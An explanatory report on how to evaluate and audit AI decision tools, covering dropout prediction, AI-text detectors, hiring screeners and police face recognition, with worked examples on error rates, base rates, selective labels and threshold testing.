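# Measuring and auditing AI in education, hiring, policing, insurance and biometric identification

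## What has to be measured, and what an evaluation regime contains

Employers, schools, police forces and insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help make decisions about individual people. A typical system takes in data about a person or a place and produces a score, a ranking or a label. Staff then act on the output, or a computer does so automatically. Measuring such a system means collecting evidence on how often its output is right, what changes once an organisation starts to use it, and whom its mistakes harm. In an audit, someone other than the people responsible checks the system, or how an organisation uses it, against stated criteria. Most of the methods come from older fields, chiefly statistics, drug testing and financial accounting.

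The company that makes a system is its vendor, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. The person who suffers the consequences of an error is usually neither, as one decision from each of five fields shows.

In hiring, a vendor sells an employer a program that scores résumés, and the employer interviews only the applicants with the highest scores. A capable applicant with a low score doesn't get an interview. In education, a state education department builds a system that estimates each pupil's chance of finishing school, and school counsellors use the estimates to decide who gets extra help. A struggling pupil whose estimate is too high may get none. In policing, a vendor supplies a map of the blocks where its software predicts crime, and commanders send patrols there, so police stop residents of a wrongly marked block more often. In insurance, an insurer buys or builds a pricing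 model, and a careful driver whom the model rates as high-risk overpays. In biometric identification, a vendor's software compares faces from a street camera with a police watchlist, and officers stop the person it matches. If the match is wrong, an innocent passer-by has to prove who they are.

### Accuracy, effect and harm

Evaluating a system means answering three separate questions: whether its output is accurate, whether using it improves anything, and who gets hurt. People often treat good accuracy as an answer to all three. The dropout warning is a useful example because it is a real system, and researchers and journalists have examined all three questions about it.

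Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil to estimate the chance of graduating on time, and sorted pupils into low, moderate and high risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked the labels against nearly a decade of records. The system sorted pupils well, since about 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those labelled high risk and roughly 90% of pupils statewide.

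Effectiveness is how much a system improves the outcome its buyer wanted to improve, compared with what would have happened without it. To estimate this, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils on either side of the borders between risk categories. These pupils have almost the same score and differ mainly in their label, so a gap in their later graduation rates suggests an effect of the label and whatever help came with it. The higher-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a 2% fall to a 12% rise, so a decade of accurate warnings may have helped or may have done nothing. The method also doesn't measure the effect on pupils far from a border.

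Accurate warnings can fail to help because several steps separate a score from an outcome. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the score becomes a category, the category informs somebody's decision, and only the decision affects the outcome. In Wisconsin, a counsellor had to look at the score, have something to offer the pupil, and offer something that worked. Perdomo and colleagues suspect that many schools lacked the guidance and resources for this. Prediction is enough by itself only where everyone already knows what the action will do. Raji and colleagues give the example of a rain forecast, which is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella because nobody doubts that umbrellas keep people dry. The effects of extra tutoring or a police patrol are less certain.

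Two analyses of Wisconsin's dropout prediction system measured different harms, so their findings can both be true even though they seem to conflict. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reported that the system was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time, and wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White ones. Pupils told The Markup's reporters that being falsely labelled high-risk was stigmatising and discouraging. Perdomo and colleagues found the system's predictions *more* accurate for non-White pupils, and worried that this gap in accuracy could put White pupils ahead of equally at-risk non-White pupils when help is allocated. An evaluator who asks only whether a system is "biased" will miss one of these harms.

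### Two kinds of error, and the threshold between them

A false positive is a case that a system wrongly flags, and a false negative is a case that it wrongly misses. "Positive" means only that the system reports finding what it looks for. In a watchlist search, a false positive is an innocent person whom officers stop, and a false negative is a wanted person who walks past. The two errors rarely do the same amount of harm or affect the same people. In car insurance pricing, the output is an amount of money, so the error is the difference between the price and what the driver's claims will cost.

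Most systems produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a flag, a match or a pass. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also flags more innocent ones, and raising it does the reverse. So the choice of threshold is partly a choice about who should bear the errors.

The false-positive rate of software that claims to recognise AI-written text depends on the software's setting and on whether people or texts are counted. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran two commercial detectors over nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. Practically every flag on applications from 2020 to 2022 had to be false, because the 2022 deadline fell one day after the release of ChatGPT. At its strictest setting, the detector GPTZero wrongly flagged between 0.5% and 1.4% of applicants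 a year. At its loosest, which also counted "mixed" texts and unsure verdicts, it wrongly flagged between 4.7% and 6.8%. The strict setting flagged only 0.1% to 0.3% of essays, a lower rate than for applicants because each applicant submitted several essays, any of which could be wrongly flagged.

The choice of product can matter even more than the setting. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared detectors on one set of academic texts written before ChatGPT, and the detectors' false positive rates ranged from under 1% to nearly 100%. No single false positive rate, such as 1%, can therefore describe AI detectors in general.

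False negatives are harder to count. Isley and colleagues could not estimate them because nobody knows which of the later essays AI wrote. The same problem arises wherever the true answer is unknown, so a vendor that states how many cases its system catches should explain how it knows.

### Base rates

How far a deployer can trust a flag depends on the base rate as well as the two error rates. The base rate is the share of all cases that have the property the system looks for. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and a university runs it on 1,000 essays.

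| | 100 essays are AI-written | 10 essays are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged (90%) | 90 | 9 |
| AI-written essays missed | 10 | 1 |
| Honest essays flagged (1%) | 9 | 9.9 |
| All flags | 99 | 18.9 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 9% | 52% |

The detector is the same in both columns. When cheating is fairly common, about one accused student in eleven is innocent. When cheating is rare, about half are, because there are so many honest essays that the 1% wrongly flagged outnumber the cheating essays the detector catches. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are wrong is *f*(1 − *b*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *b*) + *d* × *b*].

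Base rates also vary over time and between uses. Among the applicants whom Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero's strict setting flagged 1.4% in 2022, almost all of them wrongly. In 2025 it flagged 56.1%, and if its false positive rate held steady, only a tiny fraction of those flags were wrong. A flag could therefore go from worthless to strong evidence without any change in the detector. By contrast, when a street camera scans thousands of passers-by for a handful of wanted people, the base rate is close to zero.

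Even a low error rate can affect many people when a tool is used at scale. In February 2026, vice provost Bill Davis told staff at Washington State University that it was dropping Turnitin's AI detector. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Davis (2026) calculated that a 1% false positive rate would mean about 1,485 wrong flags among the 148,547 pieces of work the university had checked in one term. That is an upper figure for a 1% rate, since it treats every piece of work as honest. The memo also reports that 33% of the hearing-board cases about AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's output was the only evidence. Those cases were unproven, and some of the students may well have used AI.

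The same arithmetic explains the Wisconsin labels. Only about one pupil in ten there fails to graduate on time. The high-risk group failed at three times that rate, which is impressive sorting, but most of the group still graduated on time.

### Compared with what?

Error rates describe only a system's output. To learn whether the system changes anything, an evaluator needs a comparison group of people or places that don't use it but are otherwise as similar as possible to those that do. Suppose a school district buys a dropout warning system and graduation rises by three points the next year. If similar districts without the system also gained three points, the system had no effect on graduation. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* ranks a simple before-and-after comparison among the weakest designs because many other things could have caused the change.

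A randomised trial gives the best comparison group, because it assigns people or places at random to use the system or not, so on average the two groups differ in nothing else. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, calls this the most robust way to evaluate the impact of a police AI tool. AI tools are in one respect easy to test this way, because the deployer can control exactly who gets access and when, as the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* points out. An organisation can randomise who gets access, when they get it in a gradual roll-out, or, if everyone already has the tool, who is encouraged and trained to use it. Where randomisation is impossible, evaluators can compare cases just above and just below a threshold, as in Wisconsin, or track how the gap between users and non-users changes over time.

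Under the guidance, deployers should also record how the existing process performs before they replace it. An employer that never measured how well its recruiters read résumés, for example, cannot later show that software reads them better. According to the guidance, which the government updated in July 2025, evaluators have carried out few impact evaluations of AI so far.

### From a single audit to a standing regime

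Assurance covers all the testing, auditing, monitoring and reporting that gives other people grounds to rely on a system. An auditor of the résumé program might compare the pass rates of men and women over the past year. Assurance would also cover how the employer chose the program, what tests it went through before launch and who reads the complaints.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, take the distinction between audit and assurance from accounting, where an audit checks a firm's statements and assurance also examines the processes that produced them. For them, an AI audit looks at outcomes, usually after launch, and tends to be punitive, while assurance covers a system's whole life and tries to fix problems as they arise. In practice, people use the terms more loosely. Some writers speak of "process audits", and the UK government's *Trusted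 third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats auditing as one specialism within a future assurance profession.

An excellent audit can still change nothing if it was voluntary and no one has to act on its findings. An evaluation regime is a standing arrangement that requires both audits and action on their findings. It has six parts, and the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulation of medicines contains a version of each.

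1. An agreed measure. A drug must be safe and effective for its intended use, and the FDA judges whether its benefits outweigh its risks.
2. A required test before use. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes a series of "approval gates" at which the burden of proof lies on the developer.
3. An independent tester. Here the model is weaker than its reputation. Manufacturers run the trials, and the FDA reviews the results, though it does test batches of certain biological products itself. Its independence rests on legal powers to see trial results and patient data.
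4. Published results. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model*, developers hand over large amounts of internal documentation, which the FDA reformats for public release.
5. Monitoring in use. Companies must report incidents, failures and adverse effects to a central registry.
6. A power to stop use. The FDA can refuse approval or withdraw it, and substantial fines back its rules.

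The FDA demands all this of only some of the products it oversees. X-ray machines must meet performance standards, and most cosmetics need no prior approval. *Food and Drug Regulations*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, similarly suggests considering review before sale and reporting afterwards for AI, at least for high-risk systems. The law currently provides for the six parts very unevenly across the five uses.

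The comparison with medicines is limited because a pill is the same in every hospital, while an AI system's results depend on the deployer's threshold, the local base rate and what staff do with the output. The model itself can also change, as it did in Wisconsin, where the department refitted it every year. A single test of the product alone would therefore miss much of what determines the results.

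A single accuracy figure cannot replace these measures. In the essay example, the detector is right about 98.1% of all essays when 100 are AI-written, and about 98.9% when only 10 are. Its accuracy rises even though a larger share of its flags are wrong, and a program that never flagged anything would score higher still in the second case, at 99%. Raji and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine. A widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had a reported score above 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When outside researchers tested it on thousands of hospital patients, it missed 67% of those with sepsis and raised so many false alarms that staff came to distrust it.

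## Harms that individual complaints do not reveal

Hospital records show which patients had sepsis, so researchers could count the cases that the sepsis model missed. No comparable record identifies capable applicants whom a program rejected or careful drivers who overpaid. An organisation can wait for complaints, but the people affected often don't complain because they don't know that a system was involved and have no reason to think it misjudged them.

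### People who never learn that a system was involved

American police use of face recognition is a well-documented example. An officer submits a picture from a crime scene, software returns similar faces from a database, and the officer may pursue one as a lead. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) draws on six months of records requests to more than 100 police departments. Thirty departments supplied arrest reports, which covered more than 1,000 investigations over four years. Reporters then searched court files and contacted defendants or their lawyers, and the vast majority did not know that police had used the software.

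Police paperwork often concealed the use of face recognition. Officers wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means", or credited a witness. A Louisiana detective swore that "a credible source" had pointed to Quran Reid, a man living in Atlanta, but the source was face recognition software. Reid spent six days in jail over purchases in a state he said he had never visited. The police department in Coral Springs, Florida, attaches to every search result an instruction not to document the lead.

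Miami kept unusually detailed records. Police there ran 2,500 face recognition searches, and the related investigations led to at least 186 arrests and over 50 convictions. Only about 1 in 16 of the people arrested learned that police had used the technology. That figure is somewhat uncertain, since the reporters couldn't reach everyone, and Miami police said they had run some searches for other purposes, such as finding the social media accounts of known suspects. The 30 departments are also not a random sample. All had publicly acknowledged using face recognition, and most of the departments the reporters approached provided no arrest reports.

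### An incomplete count of wrongful arrests

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) identified at least eight people whom US police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition search. The newspaper thought these were probably a small sample. Only seven states had laws that explicitly required police to disclose that they had used face recognition. Of the 23 departments with detailed enough records, 15 had arrested people based on a match without independent evidence.

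By June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation that represents some of the people arrested, had counted 15 wrongful arrests involving false facial recognition matches (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition*, 2026). The total is at least 16, because the ACLU's list of states leaves out Kentucky, where police in the city of Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective go ahead, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

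The total also depends on what counts as a case. The Post included Jason Vernau. The software had correctly identified him as the man in the video, but the bank had given police a clip of the wrong customer. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by the ACLU lawyers Yu and Wessler, lists 14 names and leaves him out. Vernau belongs in a count of arrests where police relied too heavily on a match, but not in a count of software errors.

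Cases can take years to become public. Kimberlee Williams, the fourteenth person on that list, spent six months in jail after her arrest in June 2021, and the ACLU publicised her case only in 2026. The list includes seven people whom the Post did not count, four of whom police had arrested before the Post published its count. The rise from eight to 15 is therefore weak evidence that wrongful arrests are becoming more common. Some cases may never become public. In Reno, Nevada, a detective concluded that a colleague had wrongly jailed a man after a casino's face recognition match. She testified that she was ordered not to write a report, according to a local news story in the AI Incident Database.

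A count like this proves that such arrests happen and sets a minimum. It also shows how some of them happen. Yu and Wessler found that in at least seven cases, police had put the software's match into a photo line-up, where a witness picked out the lookalike. But the count can't show how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest, because that requires knowing how many arrests followed a match and how many of those were wrongful. Futurism reported that lawyers for the man in Reno allege "thousands of unlawful arrests", which the known cases can neither support nor refute. The count also misses any innocent person who pleads guilty. Seven of the eight people in the Post's count were Black, but such a count can't measure racial disparity because it contains only the cases that came to light.

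A review of the records from Miami's 186 arrests, or from a random sample of them, could have shown how often police arrested the wrong person. The state attorney's office told the Post that it could not commit to reviewing the arrests.

### Gaps too small for one person to see

People arrested for someone else's crime know there has been a mistake, but job applicants who are wrongly rejected usually don't, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected. Suppose a screening program passes 10% of men and 8% of equally qualified women. Out of every 100 women, 92 fail, which is two more than would fail at the men's rate, but nothing distinguishes those two from the other 90.

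The employer can compare the two selection rates, a selection rate being the share of a group's applicants whom the tool passes. Luck moves these rates around, though, so the employer needs enough applicants to tell a real gap from a chance one. Statisticians usually ask for a test with two properties. If there is no gap, it should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time (the "5% level"). If there is a gap of the stated size, it should find it 80% of the time ("80% power"). For selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of applicants needed in each group is roughly

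*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 10% and 8%, this is 7.84 × 0.1636 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200 men and 3,200 women. An employer with 100 of each would expect to pass ten men and eight women, but luck alone typically shifts that difference by about four people. Its test would find the gap less than one time in ten.

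The number of applicants needed depends heavily on the pass rates. If a tool passed 50% of men and 40% of women, about 380 men and 380 women would be enough, even though women's chances relative to men's are the same as before. If it passed 10% of men and 9% of women, the employer would need about 13,500 of each.

Even a job that draws thousands of applicants may draw few from a particular racial group. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play short online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The average position drew 2,404 applications, but only 3.6% of applicants had told the vendor or employer that they were Black, or about 86 per position.

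Combining positions provides enough data to measure gaps between groups, but can hide gaps within individual positions. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants. The ratio of these rates, called the impact ratio, is 0.90. US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data fell below 0.8 for Black applicants by more than chance would explain. These positions received more than a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The researchers could detect the gaps because they were large and because pymetrics recommends more than half of applications. If applications from Black applicants had been recommended at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 would have gone forward,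 though nobody can identify which ones.

Even this analysis covers only a minority of applicants, because race was missing for 60% of them and gender for 52%. Employers decide whether pymetrics may collect such data. The analysis excluded positions where fewer than 30 people had stated their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the harm. Analysts sometimes estimate race from names and addresses, but the researchers had no names.

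### The same rejection at every employer

Some harms appear only when someone looks at many employers together. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Kleinberg and Raghavan, analyses "algorithmic monoculture", their name for many decision-makers using the same algorithm. In their model, firms take turns hiring, and each can rank candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking that a single vendor supplies to everyone. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) explains that sharing a ranking can make hiring worse overall, even when that ranking is better for any one firm.

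*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out that if every company screened job applicants with the same program and the same criteria, each applicant would get an interview everywhere or nowhere. The philosophers Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale is unfair even if the program is highly accurate overall. Even an accurate program makes some mistakes, and if everyone uses it, the same people suffer them each time. Neither the applicant nor any single employer can see this pattern, because the applicant doesn't know which vendor scored each application and each employer sees only the applications it receives.

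Bommasani and colleagues could follow the same person from employer to employer. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% got no recommendation. Among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. The vendor rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if decisions were unrelated, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them by chance (0.418⁴). This estimate is rough because rejection rates differ between positions. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate and found that, however many applications people had made, they were rejected everywhere they applied more often than chance predicted.

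The cause was usually that different models drew on the same game results, which pymetrics kept and reused for 330 days. Different employers also shared 42 of the vendor's models, and an applicant assessed twice by the same model got the same score both times, but this kind of repeat assessment was rare.

People who would do badly in most jobs might be rejected everywhere for good reason, so the excess of repeated rejections does not prove that sharing a vendor caused it. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US firms. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as chance predicts, but its designers had deliberately made the applications about equally appealing, so employers had much less to agree on than they do with real applicants. The pymetrics study also did not test whether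 the games predict job performance, so nobody knows how many of its repeated rejections were mistakes.

The researchers also tested whether the rejected people could have succeeded elsewhere. The vendor ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers also simulated people applying only to positions linked to their own by shared applicants. These people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been unrelated.

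### Outcomes that exist only for people who got in

Rerunning a hiring program shows what it would have decided about an applicant, but not how that applicant would have done in the job. An employer learns that only about the people it hires. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes that a bank likewise learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. This is called the selective labels problem, because outcomes exist only for people whom earlier decisions let through. Lakkaraju and colleagues studied it in 2017 in bail decisions, where a judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether that person would have come back for trial.

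Suppose recruiters interviewed 200 applicants and hired 100, of whom 80 did well. A vendor tests its program on the old applications, and the program also picks 100.

| | Program picks | Program rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired, did well | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Hired, did badly | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Not hired, performance unknown | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The vendor can look only at people with a performance record. The program picked 70 of them, and 60 did well. That success rate of 86% seems better than the recruiters' 80%.

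But an employer that followed the program would hire all 100 of its picks, including 30 whom the recruiters turned down. Between 60 and 90 of the 100 would do well, depending on how many of those 30 could do the job. The recruiters' figure of 80 falls within that range, so the employer can't tell from the records whether the program is better or worse than the people it would replace. The share of capable applicants whom the program would reject is even more uncertain. It would have rejected 25% of the hires who did well, but among all 200 applicants, it could have rejected anywhere from 18% to 60% of those who could do the job.

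To narrow these ranges, an evaluator has to assume something about the missing people. The vendor's 86% holds for all 100 picks only if the 30 whom recruiters rejected would have performed as well as the picks who were hired. That is doubtful, because the recruiters met them and may have turned them down for unrecorded reasons. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives limits for cases where deciders know things that the data leave out. It gets exact answers only by assuming that, among people with the same recorded facts, selection was unrelated to the outcome.

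Selection rates require no performance data, so an employer can establish from its selection records exactly how often its program passed women and men. But it can't learn from those records whether the women it rejected would have done the job as well as the men it hired.

The most direct remedy is to select some people at random. The employer could hire ten of the 30 this way. If five did well, the best estimate would be that 15 of the 30 would do well and that the program's picks would include 75 good employees, fewer than the recruiters' 80. But a sample of ten leaves a plausible range of about 67 to 83 for the program's total, so the employer would have to hire more of the 30 and pay for those who did badly. In other settings, such as a court deciding which defendants to release, random selection would risk too much harm.

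Existing disagreements between decision-makers can sometimes replace the lottery. Suppose two recruiters each get 100 applications, assigned at random. The strict one hires 40 people, of whom 34 do well, and the lenient one hires 60, of whom 46 do well. If the lenient recruiter accepts everyone the strict one would, plus some others, then the extra 20 hires included 12 good employees whom the strict recruiter would have rejected. That assumption may fail, because recruiters may differ in taste as well as strictness, with one favouring degrees and the other experience. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this approach for many decision-makers and concludes that the assumptions needed for an exact answer are too strong.

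The comparison also gives no information about the 40 applicants whom even the lenient recruiter rejected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that people whom every decider rejects never appear in the data, so a model's predictions about them are extrapolated from other people and may be wrong. This group could grow if employers share a hiring tool, because a person whom the tool rejects everywhere has no performance record with any employer. Only a lottery that included such people would show whether they could do the job.

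## Testing face recognition in the laboratory and on the street

Face recognition is easier to test than hiring software because the tester can know the right answer in advance. A laboratory can photograph volunteers, put their pictures in a database and see whether the software finds them. The result is harder to apply to police work, where accuracy depends on the quality of the pictures, the size of the database and the threshold the police choose.

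### One-to-one checks and one-to-many searches

Face recognition software converts each face into a set of numbers and scores how similar two faces are. In a one-to-one check, such as unlocking a phone or passing a passport gate, it compares a person with a single stored picture to confirm that they are who they claim to be. In a one-to-many search, it compares one face with every picture in a database and returns the closest. Police mostly use one-to-many searches. A retrospective search starts from a still picture of an unknown suspect, and a live search starts from each face that passes a street camera.

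Software that does well in one-to-one checks can still make many mistakes in searches, because each search compares a face with thousands of others. If *q* is the chance that two strangers' faces score above the threshold, and comparisons are independent, a search of *N* pictures returns at least one wrong person with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. Software secure enough to unlock a phone for only one stranger in a million would return a wrong person in about one in six searches of 180,000 police photographs. Real comparisons aren't fully independent, because some people have many lookalikes, but the risk still grows with the size of the database.

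### A laboratory test, step by step

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, collected test pictures and videos in 2022 to evaluate software that two British police forces were using. It tested one-to-many searches because the forces ran those (NPL, 2023). NPL has since used the same material to test other companies' products, including Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, which searches custody photographs in the UK's Police National Database. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (NPL, 2025) describes the Cognitec test, which the Home Office commissioned.

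NPL began with 401 people whose identities it knew. Most came from agencies for actors and film extras, and the rest were teenage police cadets. They included similar numbers of women and men, and enough Asian, Black and White people to compare the three groups. NPL photographed each person in the style of a custody photo, facing the camera against a plain grey background. It also collected selfies and other photos from phones and ordinary cameras, taken indoors and outdoors.

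Searching only the volunteers' pictures would have been too easy, so NPL added a "filler" database of about 180,000 real custody photographs of other people from London's Metropolitan Police. It contained roughly 30,000 photographs for each combination of sex and ethnic group.

NPL then ran two sets of searches. For 3,513 of them, the database contained a custody-style picture of the volunteer, and the software had to find it from a different photograph. For another 3,914, NPL left the volunteer's own picture out, so anyone the software returned was a false match. The results give two rates:

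TPIR = searches that return the right person ÷ all searches for people who are in the database

FPIR = searches that return anyone above the threshold ÷ all searches for people who are not in the database

TPIR stands for true positive identification rate and FPIR for false positive identification rate. Neither is informative without the other, because software that returned everybody would have a perfect TPIR. With no threshold, the Cognitec software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it would also have returned a candidate whenever the right person was missing.

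The last step is a threshold sweep. The tester keeps the scores and recalculates both rates at one threshold after another.

| Threshold | TPIR, all | FPIR, all | FPIR, White | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
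| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Lowering the match threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds seven more people in every hundred but starts to produce false matches. Lowering it further to 0.70 finds almost nobody else, and a third of the searches that should return no match now return one.

False matches could still occur despite the zeros in the top row. If the 3,914 searches had been independent, finding no errors would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,300. The actual upper limit is higher, because the searches involved only 401 people, and a person who resembles someone in the database tends to cause several errors.

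### International standards and NIST's rankings

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) followed ISO/IEC 19795, the international standards for testing biometric systems. These standards define terms, specify how to report results, and distinguish a technology evaluation, which runs software on stored pictures, from a scenario evaluation, which tests a whole system on people in a staged setting. They don't set a pass mark, but the College of Policing suggests a false positive identification rate (FPIR) below 1 in 1,000 for most live camera operations in England and Wales. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the officer who authorises the use of Essex Police's cameras, reports that there was no agreed national standard and no mandatory test when the force bought them in 2024. The Home Office has since announced an independent watchdog for police use of the technology,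 in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known continuing test. It takes software submitted by vendors, runs it on its own large collections of photographs, and publishes the ranking. Buyers can then compare many products on the same task, which they can't do with a single NPL report. According to Policing Insight, 16 algorithms now miss fewer than 1% of the people they should find when the threshold is set so that 0.3% of searches for people outside the database return a false match.

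Those results are for the best products, tested on NIST's pictures. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* accepts that the rankings are invaluable for tracking progress, but argues that they are poor predictors of performance in real settings. Picture quality is a large part of the reason. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) reports an experiment on computer-generated faces in which blur, lower resolution and turned heads all increased errors, by amounts that varied with race and gender. The worst rates of missed matches were about 20 times the worst rates of false matches. NPL's volunteers, by contrast, supplied mostly sharp pictures with about 200 pixels between the eyes. British police inspectors reported in November 2026 that officers were uploading blurred pictures, and that some didn't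 know a match was only a lead.

A buyer also has to check that a ranking covers the product and the task. Corsight, the Israeli company whose software Essex Police uses, told the force that NIST had found its algorithm to be among the least biased. It cited how often software wrongly decides that two pictures show the same person. That is an error in one-to-one comparison, but Essex uses the software for one-to-many searches. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST also held no information to support the company's accuracy figures.

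### The people at risk from a false match

The differences between groups in the Cognitec test are far too large to be due to chance. At a threshold of 0.80, a search using a picture of a Black woman was about 25 times as likely to return a false match as one using a picture of a Black man (9.9% against 0.4%). The rate for White women was 0.1%. Rates also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for people over 41. The exact sizes of these differences are less certain than the overall pattern. NPL's test included only 60 Black women, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%.

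A false match in a retrospective search endangers the person the software returns, not the woman in the picture. She is the unknown person police want to identify, and if she isn't in the database, the search fails to find her. The person returned has a photograph on file and may become a suspect. Most of the people returned belong to the same group as the person in the picture, so a high FPIR for Black women mainly puts *other* Black women at risk. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, describe a man whom British police arrested for a burglary in a city he had never visited, 100 miles away, after retrospective software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

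The number of false matches in each group therefore depends on whose pictures police submit as well as on the software. NPL estimated each group's share of false matches by reweighting its searches, once to an equal mix of search pictures and once to a mix that matched police arrests. It counted a false match when a search for someone outside the database returned a top candidate at a threshold of 0.70. The arrest shares below are calculated from the numbers NPL used.

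| | Share of arrests | Share of false candidates, equal mix | Share of false candidates, arrest mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1% | 37% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Asian women | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| White women | 13% | 8% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 4% | 29% |

With an equal mix of people searched for, Black women are the largest group of people wrongly returned and White men the smallest. With the arrest mix, White men are the largest group, although the software and threshold are the same. NPL concluded that the mix of people searched for can have a larger effect than bias in the algorithm. But the algorithm's bias is still visible in the last column, where Black women appear at about nine times their share of arrests and White men at less than half of theirs.

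These shares aren't estimates for the real Police National Database, because NPL used equal numbers of filler pictures from all six groups. A police force that wanted real figures would have to repeat the calculation with its own database and search pictures.

### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

In September 2024, a year before NPL finished that report, police chiefs learned of the bias from an earlier test. They raised the threshold for searches of the Police National Database, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The chiefs reversed the change after forces objected, the Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported in December 2025.

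The forces went back to the earlier setting because they were losing investigative leads. A false candidate also seems fairly harmless if officers compare the faces themselves before acting, and typically more than one does. Critics answered that police had knowingly returned to a setting that brings more innocent women and Black people to investigators' attention, and that a shortage of leads didn't justify it.

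The two percentages include every search that returned anyone, right or wrong, so they can't settle the argument. On NPL's pictures, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removes every false match and loses about 8% of the correct ones. If police searches behaved like that, most of the lost "leads" were innocent people, and losing them saved officers' time. But a blurred still from a shop camera scores lower even when the match is correct, so the higher threshold may have made police miss many real suspects. A force could find out by rerunning the original pictures from solved cases at both thresholds and counting how many offenders and how many other people each threshold returns.

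Better software would make the choice easier. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) evaluates the software chosen for the Home Office's new face-matching service. On the same test pictures, at any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's own scale, the software found every volunteer who was in the database and returned no match for volunteers who were not. Because it made no errors in that range, its error rates did not differ between groups.

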